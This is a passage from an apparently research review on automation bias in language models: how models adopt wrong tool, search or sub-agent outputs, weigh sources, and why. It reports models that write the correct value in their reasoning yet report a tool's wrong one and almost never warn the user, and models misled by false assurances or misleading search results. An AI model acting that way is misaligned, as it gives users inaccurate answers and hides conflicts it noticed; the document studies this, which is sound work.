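Models that often adopt wrong tool returns may tend to follow whatever is in their context, or they may give a source extra weight because it is a machine, as the term "automation bias" implies. In the ward example, a model that follows its context would move as far toward "low risk" if the label came from a junior doctor's note as it would if the label came from the classifier. A model that favours machines would move further for the classifier. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it keeps the content the same and changes only the source.

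### Following advice from any source

Some small models follow hints from almost anyone. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three of them multiple-choice questions with an added hint attributed to a dog, a friend or a professor, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". The professor's hints had the largest effect, and the friend's had about the same effect as the dog's.

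The researchers measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer. The odds are the probability of choosing that answer divided by the probability of not choosing it. In two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's hint raised the log-odds by an average of at least 2. A rise of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would raise the probability of choosing an answer from 25% to 71%.

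These two models also made little use of information about the source's accuracy. Suppose a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by log[3*r*/(1 − *r*)]. The hint should therefore have no effect when *r* is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and should make the suggested answer less likely when *r* is lower. But both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the change in log-odds, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

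A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44. A professor's hint that the answer was *not* X moved the models away from X, so they weren't simply drawn to any letter they read. Much larger models may use such information better. The hints came in the user's message, so sycophancy may explain part of the effect.

Larger models can also follow bad advice when they have better evidence. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models navigate 96 maps toward the highest reward, sometimes with a recommended route that led elsewhere. Even when the models could see the whole map and every reward, the misleading advice lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no advice.

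### The same error from a tool, a user or a document

Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong content in three ways: as tool output, as information from the user, and under a "Context:" heading, similar to how some systems present retrieved documents.

| Wrong content | Adopted from tool | Adopted from user | Adopted from context | Override rate: tool | Override rate: user | Override rate: context |
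|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Code results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

On average, the models adopted wrong search results and summaries about as often from the tool as from the user, but individual models differed. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of the wrong search results from the tool and 83.7% from the user, while GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% from the tool and 74.5% from the user. The sub-agent test comes closest to comparing a machine with a person, because the user introduced the summaries with "I had someone look into these". In that test, the models adopted false claims at nearly the same rate from either source.

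Only the code results fit the idea that models favour machines. All six models adopted more wrong numbers from the executor than from the user. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the executor's wrong numbers and none of the user's. The models also rejected nearly all the wrong numbers under the context heading, so distrust of users can't explain the difference.

However, as Yang and colleagues caution, the conditions differed in more than the source. In the tool condition, the model wrote a program, ran it and read the output, while in the other two the prompt stated a number. A model that uses a program for a calculation may never work out the answer itself, so it has nothing to compare with the output. That would still be automation bias, because the output would have replaced the model's own checking, but it wouldn't require special trust in machines. Skipping the calculation can't be the whole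 explanation, though, because some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and still reported the executor's value.

The extra trust may also be partly reasonable, because nothing indicates how a user's number was obtained. A cleaner test would keep the prompt and number the same and change only whether a calculator or a colleague produced the number.

### Betting on a human or an algorithm

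Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) varied the source more directly in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024, they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music.

Every model gave the human experts higher ratings on average, by margins from 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (Llama-3-70B). Five of the eight models favoured the human on all 27 tasks. All but one of the tasks came from an earlier survey by Noah Castelo and colleagues, in which people favoured the human on 77% of them.

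The comparison was slightly unfair to the algorithm, because the prompt described the human as a relevant specialist, such as a pilot, but the algorithm only as "an algorithm". Calling it an expert algorithm narrowed the gap in ratings, and calling it an "LLM agent" widened it. The models rated the humans higher in both cases.

The second experiment adapted the design that Dietvorst and colleagues used to study algorithm aversion in people. The prompt listed ten past cases, each with an expert's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One predictor had been right nine times and the other five times. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. The experiment covered six tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The expert and the algorithm each had the better record in half of the trials, so a model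 that always bet on the better record would choose each half the time.

The models bet on the algorithm too often. They chose it in 69.9% of bets about students' performance. In the heart disease task, they chose it in 52.8% of bets and the cardiologist in 34.6%, and made no choice in the rest. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 35 showed a significant bias toward the algorithm and three toward the human. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group favoured neither, so the bias probably came from the labels.

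Some preference for the algorithm could be reasonable, since statistical models outperform people on some forecasting tasks. But the records in the prompt were strong evidence. Suppose a bettor starts by expecting the algorithm to be right 75% of the time and the human 60%. After seeing the human get nine out of ten right and the algorithm five, the bettor should switch to the human unless those expectations rest on the equivalent of at least 27 earlier cases for each.

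In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The stated preference for humans had mostly disappeared. Only GPT-5 rated humans and the algorithm significantly differently on average, and it rated the algorithm higher. All six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance, although they still tended to prefer human experts for subjective tasks.

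The betting had also improved. Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to each round of bets, and the coefficients imply roughly these success rates on a typical task:

| Models | Chose the better predictor when it was the algorithm | Chose the better predictor when it was the human |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 78% | 31% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 98% | 93% |
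| Larger models, 2026 | 99.6% | 96% |

The remaining bias toward the algorithm was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.06), but its estimated size was still substantial. In 2024, the smaller models' odds of a correct bet were 7.7 times as high when the algorithm was the better predictor, and in 2026 they were still 4.3 times as high. The newer models made so few mistakes with records of nine and five that a bias had little chance to affect their choices. Closer records, such as seven and six, would be a harder test.

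### Advice from other AI models

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models treat other AI models differently from people. They showed 12 open models a question and the same wrong answer from each of seven other participants. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer it had given alone, which is close to an override rate.

This rate was 13.3% when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The increase for AI assistants was statistically significant, but the decrease for humans was not. All three rates were well below the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch found in the 1950s, when people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give the wrong answer.

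A preference for the model's own group explains the higher rate for AI assistants better than trust in machines does. Soffer and colleagues also assigned models to a blue group, with no explanation of what the groups meant. The models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from the blue group and 4.2% when it came from the green group. In another version, they adopted it 16.4% of the time when it came from models of their own family and 6.9% when it came from GPT models. GPT models are machines too, so trust in machines can't explain that drop.

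The effects of group identity mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and the average effect of group labels was no longer significant.

Credentials had a larger effect than group labels. When the models answered without reasoning and were told nothing about their own status, they adopted 19.6% of wrong answers from "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" participants and 6.2% from participants without such a credential. Neither credential is good evidence that a physics answer is correct.

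Models may also treat their own answers differently from those of other models. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found this in debates between models. In a test by Satla and Nagaraj, 40 models rated the same answer 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own rather than another model's. But in a matched test, 34 models corrected every wrong answer under either label.

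In literary judgments, models have strongly preferred work labelled as human. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 13 models and 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 styles, and the other was GPT-4's version. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. For people, the difference was 13.7 points.

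The preference is much weaker for other kinds of text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed only slightly less with statements attributed to a language model than with the same statements attributed to a person. Mistral showed the strongest effect, yet its agreement was less than one percentage point lower when statements were attributed to a language model than when they had no attribution.

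Models lean toward algorithms for forecasts and toward humans for literature, which a general trust in machines would not explain. They may have learned which jobs people expect machines to do well. If so, they are probably most inclined to trust machine outputs like a hospital classifier's risk score.

### When models ignore a correct tool

An experiment in which the tool is always wrong can't show whether a model trusts tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in open models trained to solve mathematics problems using Python programs. They called a case "Tool Ignored" if the program's result was correct but the model kept its own reasoning and answered incorrectly.

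One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave that instead. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of four models and four sets of problems.

In a wider audit of more than 32,000 solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the program's output in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers. The model kept its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. Some of this distrust may have been justified, because the model wrote the program itself and a flawed program can still run. When Xu and colleagues steered the models to accept every result, accuracy fell.

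The 15% figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often a model rejects a correct result. For a model that solves 60% of the problems, 15% of its errors would be 6% of all problems. A language model did the labelling, and its instructions allowed it to count a program's result as correct if the "thinking" was correct. The prompt may also have encouraged some of the models to ignore their tools. For two of the eight models in the wider study, it described code results as "only auxiliary" and told the model it could choose whether to believe them.

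These findings are compatible with the high adoption rates that Yang and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues' executor worked properly, so their models never had a faulty result to accept. The tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues' models had a single expression to evaluate, and six of them almost never rejected a correct result. A competition problem can require pages of reasoning, with a program computing only part of the solution. That reasoning is also in the model's context and may outweigh a single line of output.

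Soffer and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept a majority's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. More reasoning may therefore reduce over-reliance but also cause some under-reliance.

### Do models trust a tool less after it makes a mistake?

A sensible user trusts a tool less after catching it in an error. An experimenter could test whether a model does the same by making a tool obviously wrong on its first few calls, then comparing the agent's override rate on later calls with that of an agent whose tool was correct at first. Existing studies offer only indirect evidence.

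The betting experiment shows that recent models can use a track record. But the prompt listed ten cases with the correct outcome beside each prediction. During a task, an agent would have to notice the errors itself, often without learning the right answer.

Older agents seem to have been bad at recognising and ignoring unreliable tool results. Zhang and colleagues found that persistently misleading results could make an agent do worse than it would with no evidence. An agent that ignored those results should have done about as well as one with no evidence.

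The agents that Yang and colleagues tested responded to faulty tools, often by making more calls than they did with working ones. Nearly every model did so with the code executor. The extra calls may mean the models suspected a problem, but running the program again returned the same wrong number, and many models then accepted it.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, although it involves speakers instead of tools. Models built block structures from the instructions of speakers who differed in reliability, and learned after each attempt whether the structure was correct. They also rated their confidence each time, so the researchers could see whether it changed with experience of a speaker. The researchers left Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 out of the main experiment because, in a pilot, both reported near-maximum confidence regardless of the speaker.

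Developers can also track reliability outside the model. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that estimates how reliable each AI adviser is and updates the estimate when feedback shows whether the adviser was right. The estimates responded to the feedback but did not fully match the advisers' true accuracy. The method also depends on quick feedback, and a hospital may not find out for days whether a "low risk" score was wrong.

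## Why would a language model defer to an output it could correct?

No experiment has isolated the cause of this deference. Several explanations fit some of the evidence, and more than one may be right. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain it, because models accept a tool's wrong answers to questions they answer correctly without the tool. Some write the right number in their reasoning and then report the tool's wrong one.

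### Not noticing, not checking and noticing without acting

Three failures can produce the same wrong answer. In the ward example, a model might compare the "low risk" score with the chart and not notice that it conflicts with the falling blood pressure. It might skip the comparison, even though it would have found the conflict by making it. Or it might mention the conflict and recommend routine monitoring anyway. "Noticing" here means only that some sign of the conflict appears in the model's text or internal activity. A reminder to check the chart could help a model that skipped the comparison but would add little for one that had already found the conflict.

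A model may defer to an output it could correct because it doesn't check it. Liu and Gao tested whether deepseek-chat could refute the false assurances that had misled it during code audits. In separate calls, they gave it the analyser's claims again and asked it to check each one against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It rejected only 2% of the true assurances, so it wasn't simply disputing every claim that code was safe. Its main failure in the audits was therefore probably that it didn't check the assurances.

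This test used one model, and a request to check a claim may itself suggest that the claim is doubtful. The model also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, so it may have rejected false alarms partly because it readily dismisses warnings in general.

Even correct tool outputs can replace a model's reasoning. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. They chose problems for which a program is useful but not sufficient. For example, a program can search thousands of values for a minimum, but that doesn't prove that no lower value exists.

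With the tool, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the reasoning got slightly worse. Solutions with correct answers left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% without the tool. A judge model preferred the reasoning written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons. These differences are small, and for two of the seven models the judge preferred the reasoning written with the tool. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested. The gap generally widened as models made more tool calls, but harder problems may require more calls. Because the tool worked correctly throughout, the experiment shows that models skipped steps but doesn't test whether they would accept the tool's errors.

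**Noticing without acting.** Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning from runs where a model had adopted a plausible but wrong tool output. Another model judged whether that reasoning mentioned any conflict or problem with the output, and whether it contained the correct answer. The table shows results for the four models with the most readable reasoning.

| Model | Code: mentioned a conflict | Code: mentioned the correct value | Search: mentioned a conflict | Search: mentioned the correct answer |
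|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |

In the runs where the two Qwen models adopted a wrong code result, they nearly always mentioned a conflict, and they mentioned the correct value in about two-thirds or more of the runs, but they rarely warned the user. Qwen3-30B-Think never did so in its 355 runs, and Qwen3-235B-Think did so in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models and both tools, 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong content included a warning. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

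Models can also express doubt without becoming more careful. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B misleading search results, more hedging in its first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. Similarly, in Liu and Gao's audits, 35 of Qwen-plus's answers disputed a false alarm, but 14 of those still called the repaired function vulnerable. Those verdicts may have had other causes, since Qwen-plus called most functions vulnerable.

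### What reasoning traces and probes can show

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, is weaker evidence of why the model deferred than it looks. Research cited by Liu and Gao has found that the reasoning a model states may not be what determined its answer. If a trace contains the correct value, we know the model produced that value, but not why it reported a different one. The model may have treated its own calculation as a rough estimate and the executor's as exact, which would usually be sensible.

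The Qwen traces contain the models' full reasoning, while the GPT and Gemini traces contain only summaries. The low GPT figures could therefore mean that those models noticed fewer conflicts or that the summaries left them out. For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Yang and colleagues could read the final reasoning in only three of the 214 runs where it adopted a wrong code result.

The conflict label is also broad, since it includes remarks about rounding, formatting and failed execution. Three people checked the judge's labels on 403 of the Qwen models' search traces. When the judge reported a conflict, at least two of the three agreed 84% of the time, so the search figures are probably somewhat too high. Nobody checked the code traces this way. All the percentages come from runs in which the model adopted the wrong result, so they can't show how often noticing a conflict led a model to reject the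 result instead.

Yang and colleagues looked for a more direct sign in three models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations just after the first result came back from the code executor. Using only runs in which the model had accepted the result, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell correct results from corrupted ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

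The models' activations therefore differed between correct and corrupted results even when the models accepted both. That is evidence against a complete failure to detect the errors, but a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. It may also detect something other than errors, such as unusual-looking numbers, since multiplying a printed number can add decimal places.

Changing a model's activations can show whether it uses the information. Yang and colleagues computed the average difference between activations after corrupted results and after correct ones. Adding a little of this difference to Qwen3-30B's activations lowered its adoption rate from 58% to 45%, and subtracting the same amount raised it to 86%. For Gemma-4-31B, whose probe was perfect, the rate stayed between 25% and 28%. Qwen's answers seem to depend on this difference, whatever it represents, but there is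 little sign that Gemma's do.

### Training with tools that work

Developers often train models to use tools by rewarding correct final answers. If the tools in training are nearly always right, copying their output nearly always earns the reward. Suppose a code executor is wrong on 10 of 10,000 problems, and a model that questions its results corrects eight of those errors but replaces 20 correct results with wrong answers. That model ends up with 12 fewer correct answers than a model that copies everything, so training would push it to question less.

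If this is the cause, training with reliable tools should increase deference, especially toward the kinds of tool that were most reliable. The evidence that such training increases deference at all is mostly indirect. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that rewarding only correct final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per problem, more than the problems seemed to need. But a model can call tools more often without trusting their results more. According to Xu and colleagues, training a model to imitate examples of tool use ties it to the patterns in those examples. If so, a model that never sees a tool's result rejected would have no pattern for rejecting one.

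*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a reward scheme that scores each segment of a run instead of crediting the whole run for its final answer. The segment in which the model takes in a tool's output gets a negative score if the output didn't help. Models trained this way lost only a little accuracy when forced to use a tool that returned useless output. The reward scheme may therefore affect how readily models copy a tool's output, though useless output is easier to recognise than a plausible error.

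Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by training three models on 194 successful searches in which every result was correct. Adoption of wrong search results rose by 12.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6.1 for Gemma-4-31B and barely changed for Qwen3-30B. Even the rise for GPT-OSS-20B is doubtful support, because its adoption rate was still 9.7 points above where it started when they added 64 examples of a model resisting wrong results. All the examples came from Qwen3-30B, and GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate with correct search results, so imitating another model's text may have made it worse in general.

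The second prediction doesn't fit well either. Code executors are more reliable than web pages, so models should give up correct answers more readily for an executor. But the override rate was 56.4% for plausible search errors and 50.9% for small code errors with the correct sign. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of error aren't equally easy to spot.

The training explanation is plausible, but it is largely untested for commercial models. Outside researchers generally can't see how often tools failed during those models' training. Researchers could test the explanation properly by training copies of one model with tools of different reliability and then giving every copy the same wrong tool outputs.

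### The pull of context over stored knowledge

A model can draw on facts it learned in training and on the text in its context. If that text generally outweighs what the model learned, a wrong tool output would mislead it for the same reason any other false passage would. The source of the text should then make little difference, and models should be easier to mislead on subjects they know less about.

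Researchers studied this conflict before agents were common. ClashEval, a 2024 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, gave models retrieved text containing errors. According to Liu and Gao's summary, the models adopted the wrong content over their own correct answers in more than 60% of cases, but less often when the error was less plausible. Xie and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models readily accepted coherent evidence that contradicted their stored knowledge. The same models favoured evidence that agreed with that knowledge, which limited the influence of context.

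Yang and colleagues' results for search fit this explanation. Models adopted wrong search content about as often from a user as from the tool, and slightly more often when it appeared under a "Context:" heading. The results for code don't fit, because the models rejected nearly all the wrong numbers that appeared as plain context.

Differences between types of arithmetic are also consistent with models deferring more often when their own knowledge is weaker. The override rate was 13.0% for addition, 42.1% for multiplication and 57.7% for logarithms, even though it counts only problems that the models usually solved alone. But the same pattern would appear if models sensibly trusted themselves less on harder problems, or if they skipped checks that took more steps.

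Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle such conflicts. Most language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to the current position, and MLP layers, which seem to store many facts. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that read both pictures and text. When a picture contradicted what a model had learned, a small set of heads in its upper layers largely determined which one the model followed. Attention pushed the output towards the picture, while the MLP layers pushed it towards stored knowledge.

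An attention head may not always favour the same side. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some heads promote context and others promote memory, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) adds that a full account would have to include the MLP layers, which its experiments on attention heads left largely unexamined.

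*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers whether the attention heads that help stored facts prevail suppress the false statement in particular or copying in general. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them would make a model resist wrong tool outputs but also ignore correct ones.

This research mostly studies conflicts between facts a model remembers and a false statement or a picture it is given. It may help to explain why the answer "Albert II" replaced "Laika". No one has tested whether the same components determine if a model uses its own arithmetic or an executor's output.

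### A habit of agreement

Developers usually adjust language models using people's judgments of which answers are better. People often prefer answers that agree with them, which is a common explanation for sycophancy. Liu and Gao cite research in which models often abandoned a correct answer when someone challenged it, even with an invalid argument. The same tendency could lead models to defer to the outputs of tools.

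If models deferred to tools because they tend to agree with users, users should influence them at least as much as tools do. That was roughly true for search results, but in arithmetic, models adopted far more wrong numbers from the executor than from users. A general habit of agreeing should also make a model accept false alarms as readily as false assurances, but deepseek-chat disputed most of the false alarms.

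Liu and Gao suggest a narrower explanation, in which models trained to agree are more likely to accept statements that reduce the scope of the task, such as assurances, than statements that don't, such as alarms. They also suggest that a prompt about security may make alarms stand out more than assurances. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models may also defer because they are following the developer's instructions. In Yang and colleagues' code test, the prompt that offered the executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem," while the prompt without a tool told the model to "solve the problem yourself". In the search test, the researchers used the no-tool prompt when the user supplied the information. If they did the same for arithmetic, the different instructions could account for much of the gap between the executor and the user, since a model told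 to use the executor may treat reporting its output as the task. This can't explain the search results as easily, because the search prompt only said that a tool was available.

The clearest test of the agreement explanation would compare the same model before and after preference training, with identical tool outputs and instructions. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Early results that steer later steps

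An agent's first tool result becomes part of the text it reads at every later step. A wrong result can shape the agent's next search, which may return more material on the wrong subject. If this explanation is right, an error early in a task should do more harm than the same error later, and some of the harm should remain after the tool starts returning correct results again.

Zhang and colleagues found a pattern like this in Qwen2.5-7B. Corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the damage caused by corrupting every result. GPT-4o was much less affected by one corrupted result but still failed when the corruption continued. Zhang and colleagues describe these as different patterns of failure and don't claim to have found the mechanism.

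But in another of their tests, where the first search returned a page on a related but wrong topic and later searches worked, the later evidence restored most of the lost performance. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the kind of wrong page matters or the conflict comes from how each test measured success.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict failure from the first step alone, using features such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. The predictor scored 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance. These scores don't necessarily show that the first step decides the outcome, because the runs included some with good evidence and some with persistently bad evidence, and the predictor may mainly have distinguished between them. On runs where only the first result was misleading, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.516.

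Misleading history can also come from earlier turns of a conversation. *When History Lies* (2026) trained a small model to choose the right tool call despite errors in the record of earlier calls. On functions that weren't in its training data, the model scored 74.3% with the misleading history and 74.5% with the original history. Training can therefore change how much earlier steps influence a model, at least when it selects tools.

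Early steering can't be the general explanation for deference. In most of Wang and Vemuri's runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the agent made only one call, so there was no later result to steer. Yang and colleagues' code test doesn't isolate the effect of early steering, because the executor repeated the same error on every call.

### Assurances that end the search

Liu and Gao propose that models investigate a warning because it gives them something to look for, but treat an assurance as a reason to stop looking. That would explain why the models looked for the checks that false alarms listed as missing. When a note listed a check as present, they more often repeated the claim as fact, with phrases such as "the static analysis notes confirm", and moved on to other operations.

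The proposal is about skipped checks, so it predicts that a model will do much better when asked to check, as deepseek-chat did. It also predicts that models that check assurances will resist false ones. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and false assurances barely affected its accuracy in the first test.

Misreading the code seems a less likely cause. In a preliminary study, Liu and Gao examined 337 claims that deepseek-chat made about the structure of short Python programs, such as whether a line runs, and found no errors. Its claims about individual parts of the C and C++ functions were also almost always correct. In several audits, the model abandoned its own correct judgment and deferred to a note.

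The main rival explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute a false alarm by finding one check that exists, but to refute a false assurance it may have to establish that no such check exists anywhere relevant. When Liu and Gao asked the model for verification on 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired functions but every false assurance for only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Difficulty may therefore account for part of the difference.

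The difficulty of checking probably isn't the whole explanation, because making the check easier didn't help. One version of the audit printed each line of code beside the note that cited it, so a false assurance appeared next to a line that contradicted it. The models were no more accurate than with the ordinary notes, though this doesn't show that they ignored the printed code.

An automated output could also end a model's search in tasks other than coding. A "low risk" score might lead a model to stop looking for signs of sepsis, and a number from an executor might lead it to stop calculating. Nobody has shown this directly. An experimenter could give a model claims that are equally hard to check, each with a true warning, a false assurance or no note, and measure how much of its reasoning concerns the relevant operation.

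### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Wang and Vemuri report that stronger models defer more, while Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopt fewer errors. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

Wang and Vemuri tested four sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), rarely managed to call the classifier. Agreement with the classifier was 60% at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion, so nearly all of the increase came between two very small models.

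That step was mostly an improvement. Without the classifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model categorised at most 10% of papers correctly in any group. With it, the model still scored 12 to 28 percentage points below the classifier alone, because it often departed from the classifier's better answer. The larger models had learned to use the classifier, which does not necessarily mean they trusted it too much. Differences between model families were as large as the effect of size. Mistral and OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters agreed with the classifier far less often than Qwen did.

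Yang and colleagues measured how often much larger models adopted wrong outputs. The table gives override rates for plausible search errors, replaced claims in sub-agent reports and the smaller code errors.

| Smaller → larger model | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B → 235B | 75.2% → 66.4% | 21.5% → 21.4% | 52.2% → 34.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B → 31B | 69.8% → 48.6% | 49.0% → 14.1% | 14.9% → 14.9% |
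| GPT-5.4-nano → mini | 76.4% → 66.0% | 31.3% → 19.1% | 60.2% → 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B → 120B | 74.9% → 69.6% | 33.0% → 14.4% | 55.5% → 59.2% |

The larger model did better in most comparisons, but GPT-OSS-120B still gave up more than half of its correct answers to wrong search and code results. The models in each pair may also differ in more than size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

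Neither study shows how model size affects the quality of a model's choices when a tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Wang and Vemuri's classifier was better than the agent's unaided reading, so more agreement with it could be an improvement. Yang and colleagues' altered outputs were always wrong, so adopting them less often was always better. Both sets of results are consistent with larger models being better at using good tools and at rejecting bad ones.

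Longer reasoning made the override rate much lower for some errors. For search, the rate was 38.5% for the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering and 75.2% for the ordinary version. For code, the rates were 37.0% and 52.2%. The larger Qwen model also improved on both tools. Neither model improved with the sub-agent, where a model without the source document has little to reason from. Reasoning also didn't help Qwen3-30B with the larger code errors, where its override rate was 27.2% with reasoning and 22.6% without.

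The traces suggest why reasoning has limits. The Qwen models often worked out the right value and still reported the wrong one. In Liu and Gao's audits, reasoning made DeepSeek's flash model more likely to call code vulnerable. When it had no notes, it called 36% of functions vulnerable without reasoning and 69% with it. With reasoning, false assurances no longer made it miss more flaws, but it openly disputed only 14% of those assurances, compared with 28% without reasoning. Its resistance seems to have come more from a general tendency to call code vulnerable than from recognizing false notes.

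### How these causes compare with human ones

**Limited attention.** A pilot with several jobs checks a reliable aid less often because he can't watch everything. A model has its whole input in context, but it can write only a limited amount of reasoning. Liu and Gao ran their reasoning models at low effort because, at the default setting, the models often used up a budget of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before reaching a verdict. A model that accepts an assurance about one operation has more of its budget left for the others. But models also defer when their only task is a single sum, and people show automation bias in single tasks too, so competition between tasks can't be the whole cause in either case.

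**Learned trust.** People come to trust an aid by watching it succeed. Training a model with reliable tools may have a similar effect. But a nurse learns about the particular alarm on her ward, and she can remember one bad failure on her next shift. A model learns in training what to expect from kinds of tools, and its parameters normally don't change when a tool fails in use. Its next conversation starts with the same expectations unless the developer retrains it or gives it a record of past failures.

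A review that Liu and Gao cite found that the effort of checking affects how much clinicians over-rely on decision aids. Models showed an apparently similar pattern, adopting more errors in logarithms than in addition. People may avoid a check because it is tiring or dull, but we don't need to assume that a model finds it either. The longer calculation may give the model more chances to go wrong, or training may have favoured shorter answers.

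**Fear of blame.** A doctor may follow a hospital's software because ignoring it would be harder to defend if the patient died. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directives. A model can write about responsibility, but nothing in the experiments with models suggests that concern about blame affects its answers. Rewarding a model for correct final answers wouldn't give it a reason to shift blame to a tool, because a wrong answer earns no credit even if the tool supplied it.

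**Fatigue.** A clinician near the end of a shift may accept a result that she would have questioned in the morning. A model doesn't tire in this way, because it reads its thousandth chart of the day with the same parameters as its first. If a long conversation makes the model less accurate, starting a new one clears the accumulated text.

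## Which cockpit and clinical safeguards reduce over-reliance in people?

Several safeguards have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but none has eliminated it. Letting people see an aid fail during training helps, and so does making them think about a case before they see the aid's advice. Both help much more than just telling people to check.

Reminders may do little because some people who follow a wrong aid already know of the evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an ethics article, calls this strong automation bias, and calls the bias weak when people never consult the evidence.

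### Getting people to cross-check

A pilot who gets a fire warning can compare it with the engine's other instruments before shutting the engine down. This works best if those instruments don't depend on the sensor that triggered the warning, because a single fault is then unlikely to affect both.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) measured how thoroughly people check an automated aid's diagnoses in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. In their experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid announced faults and diagnosed their causes, and the students could call up readings to verify each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly but the last one incorrectly, and 74% of the students acted on the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, these students had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings,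 compared with 89% for those who caught the error.

The more careful students may also have understood the system better, so checking may not explain the whole difference. Checking also did not always prevent the error, since a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to refute it.

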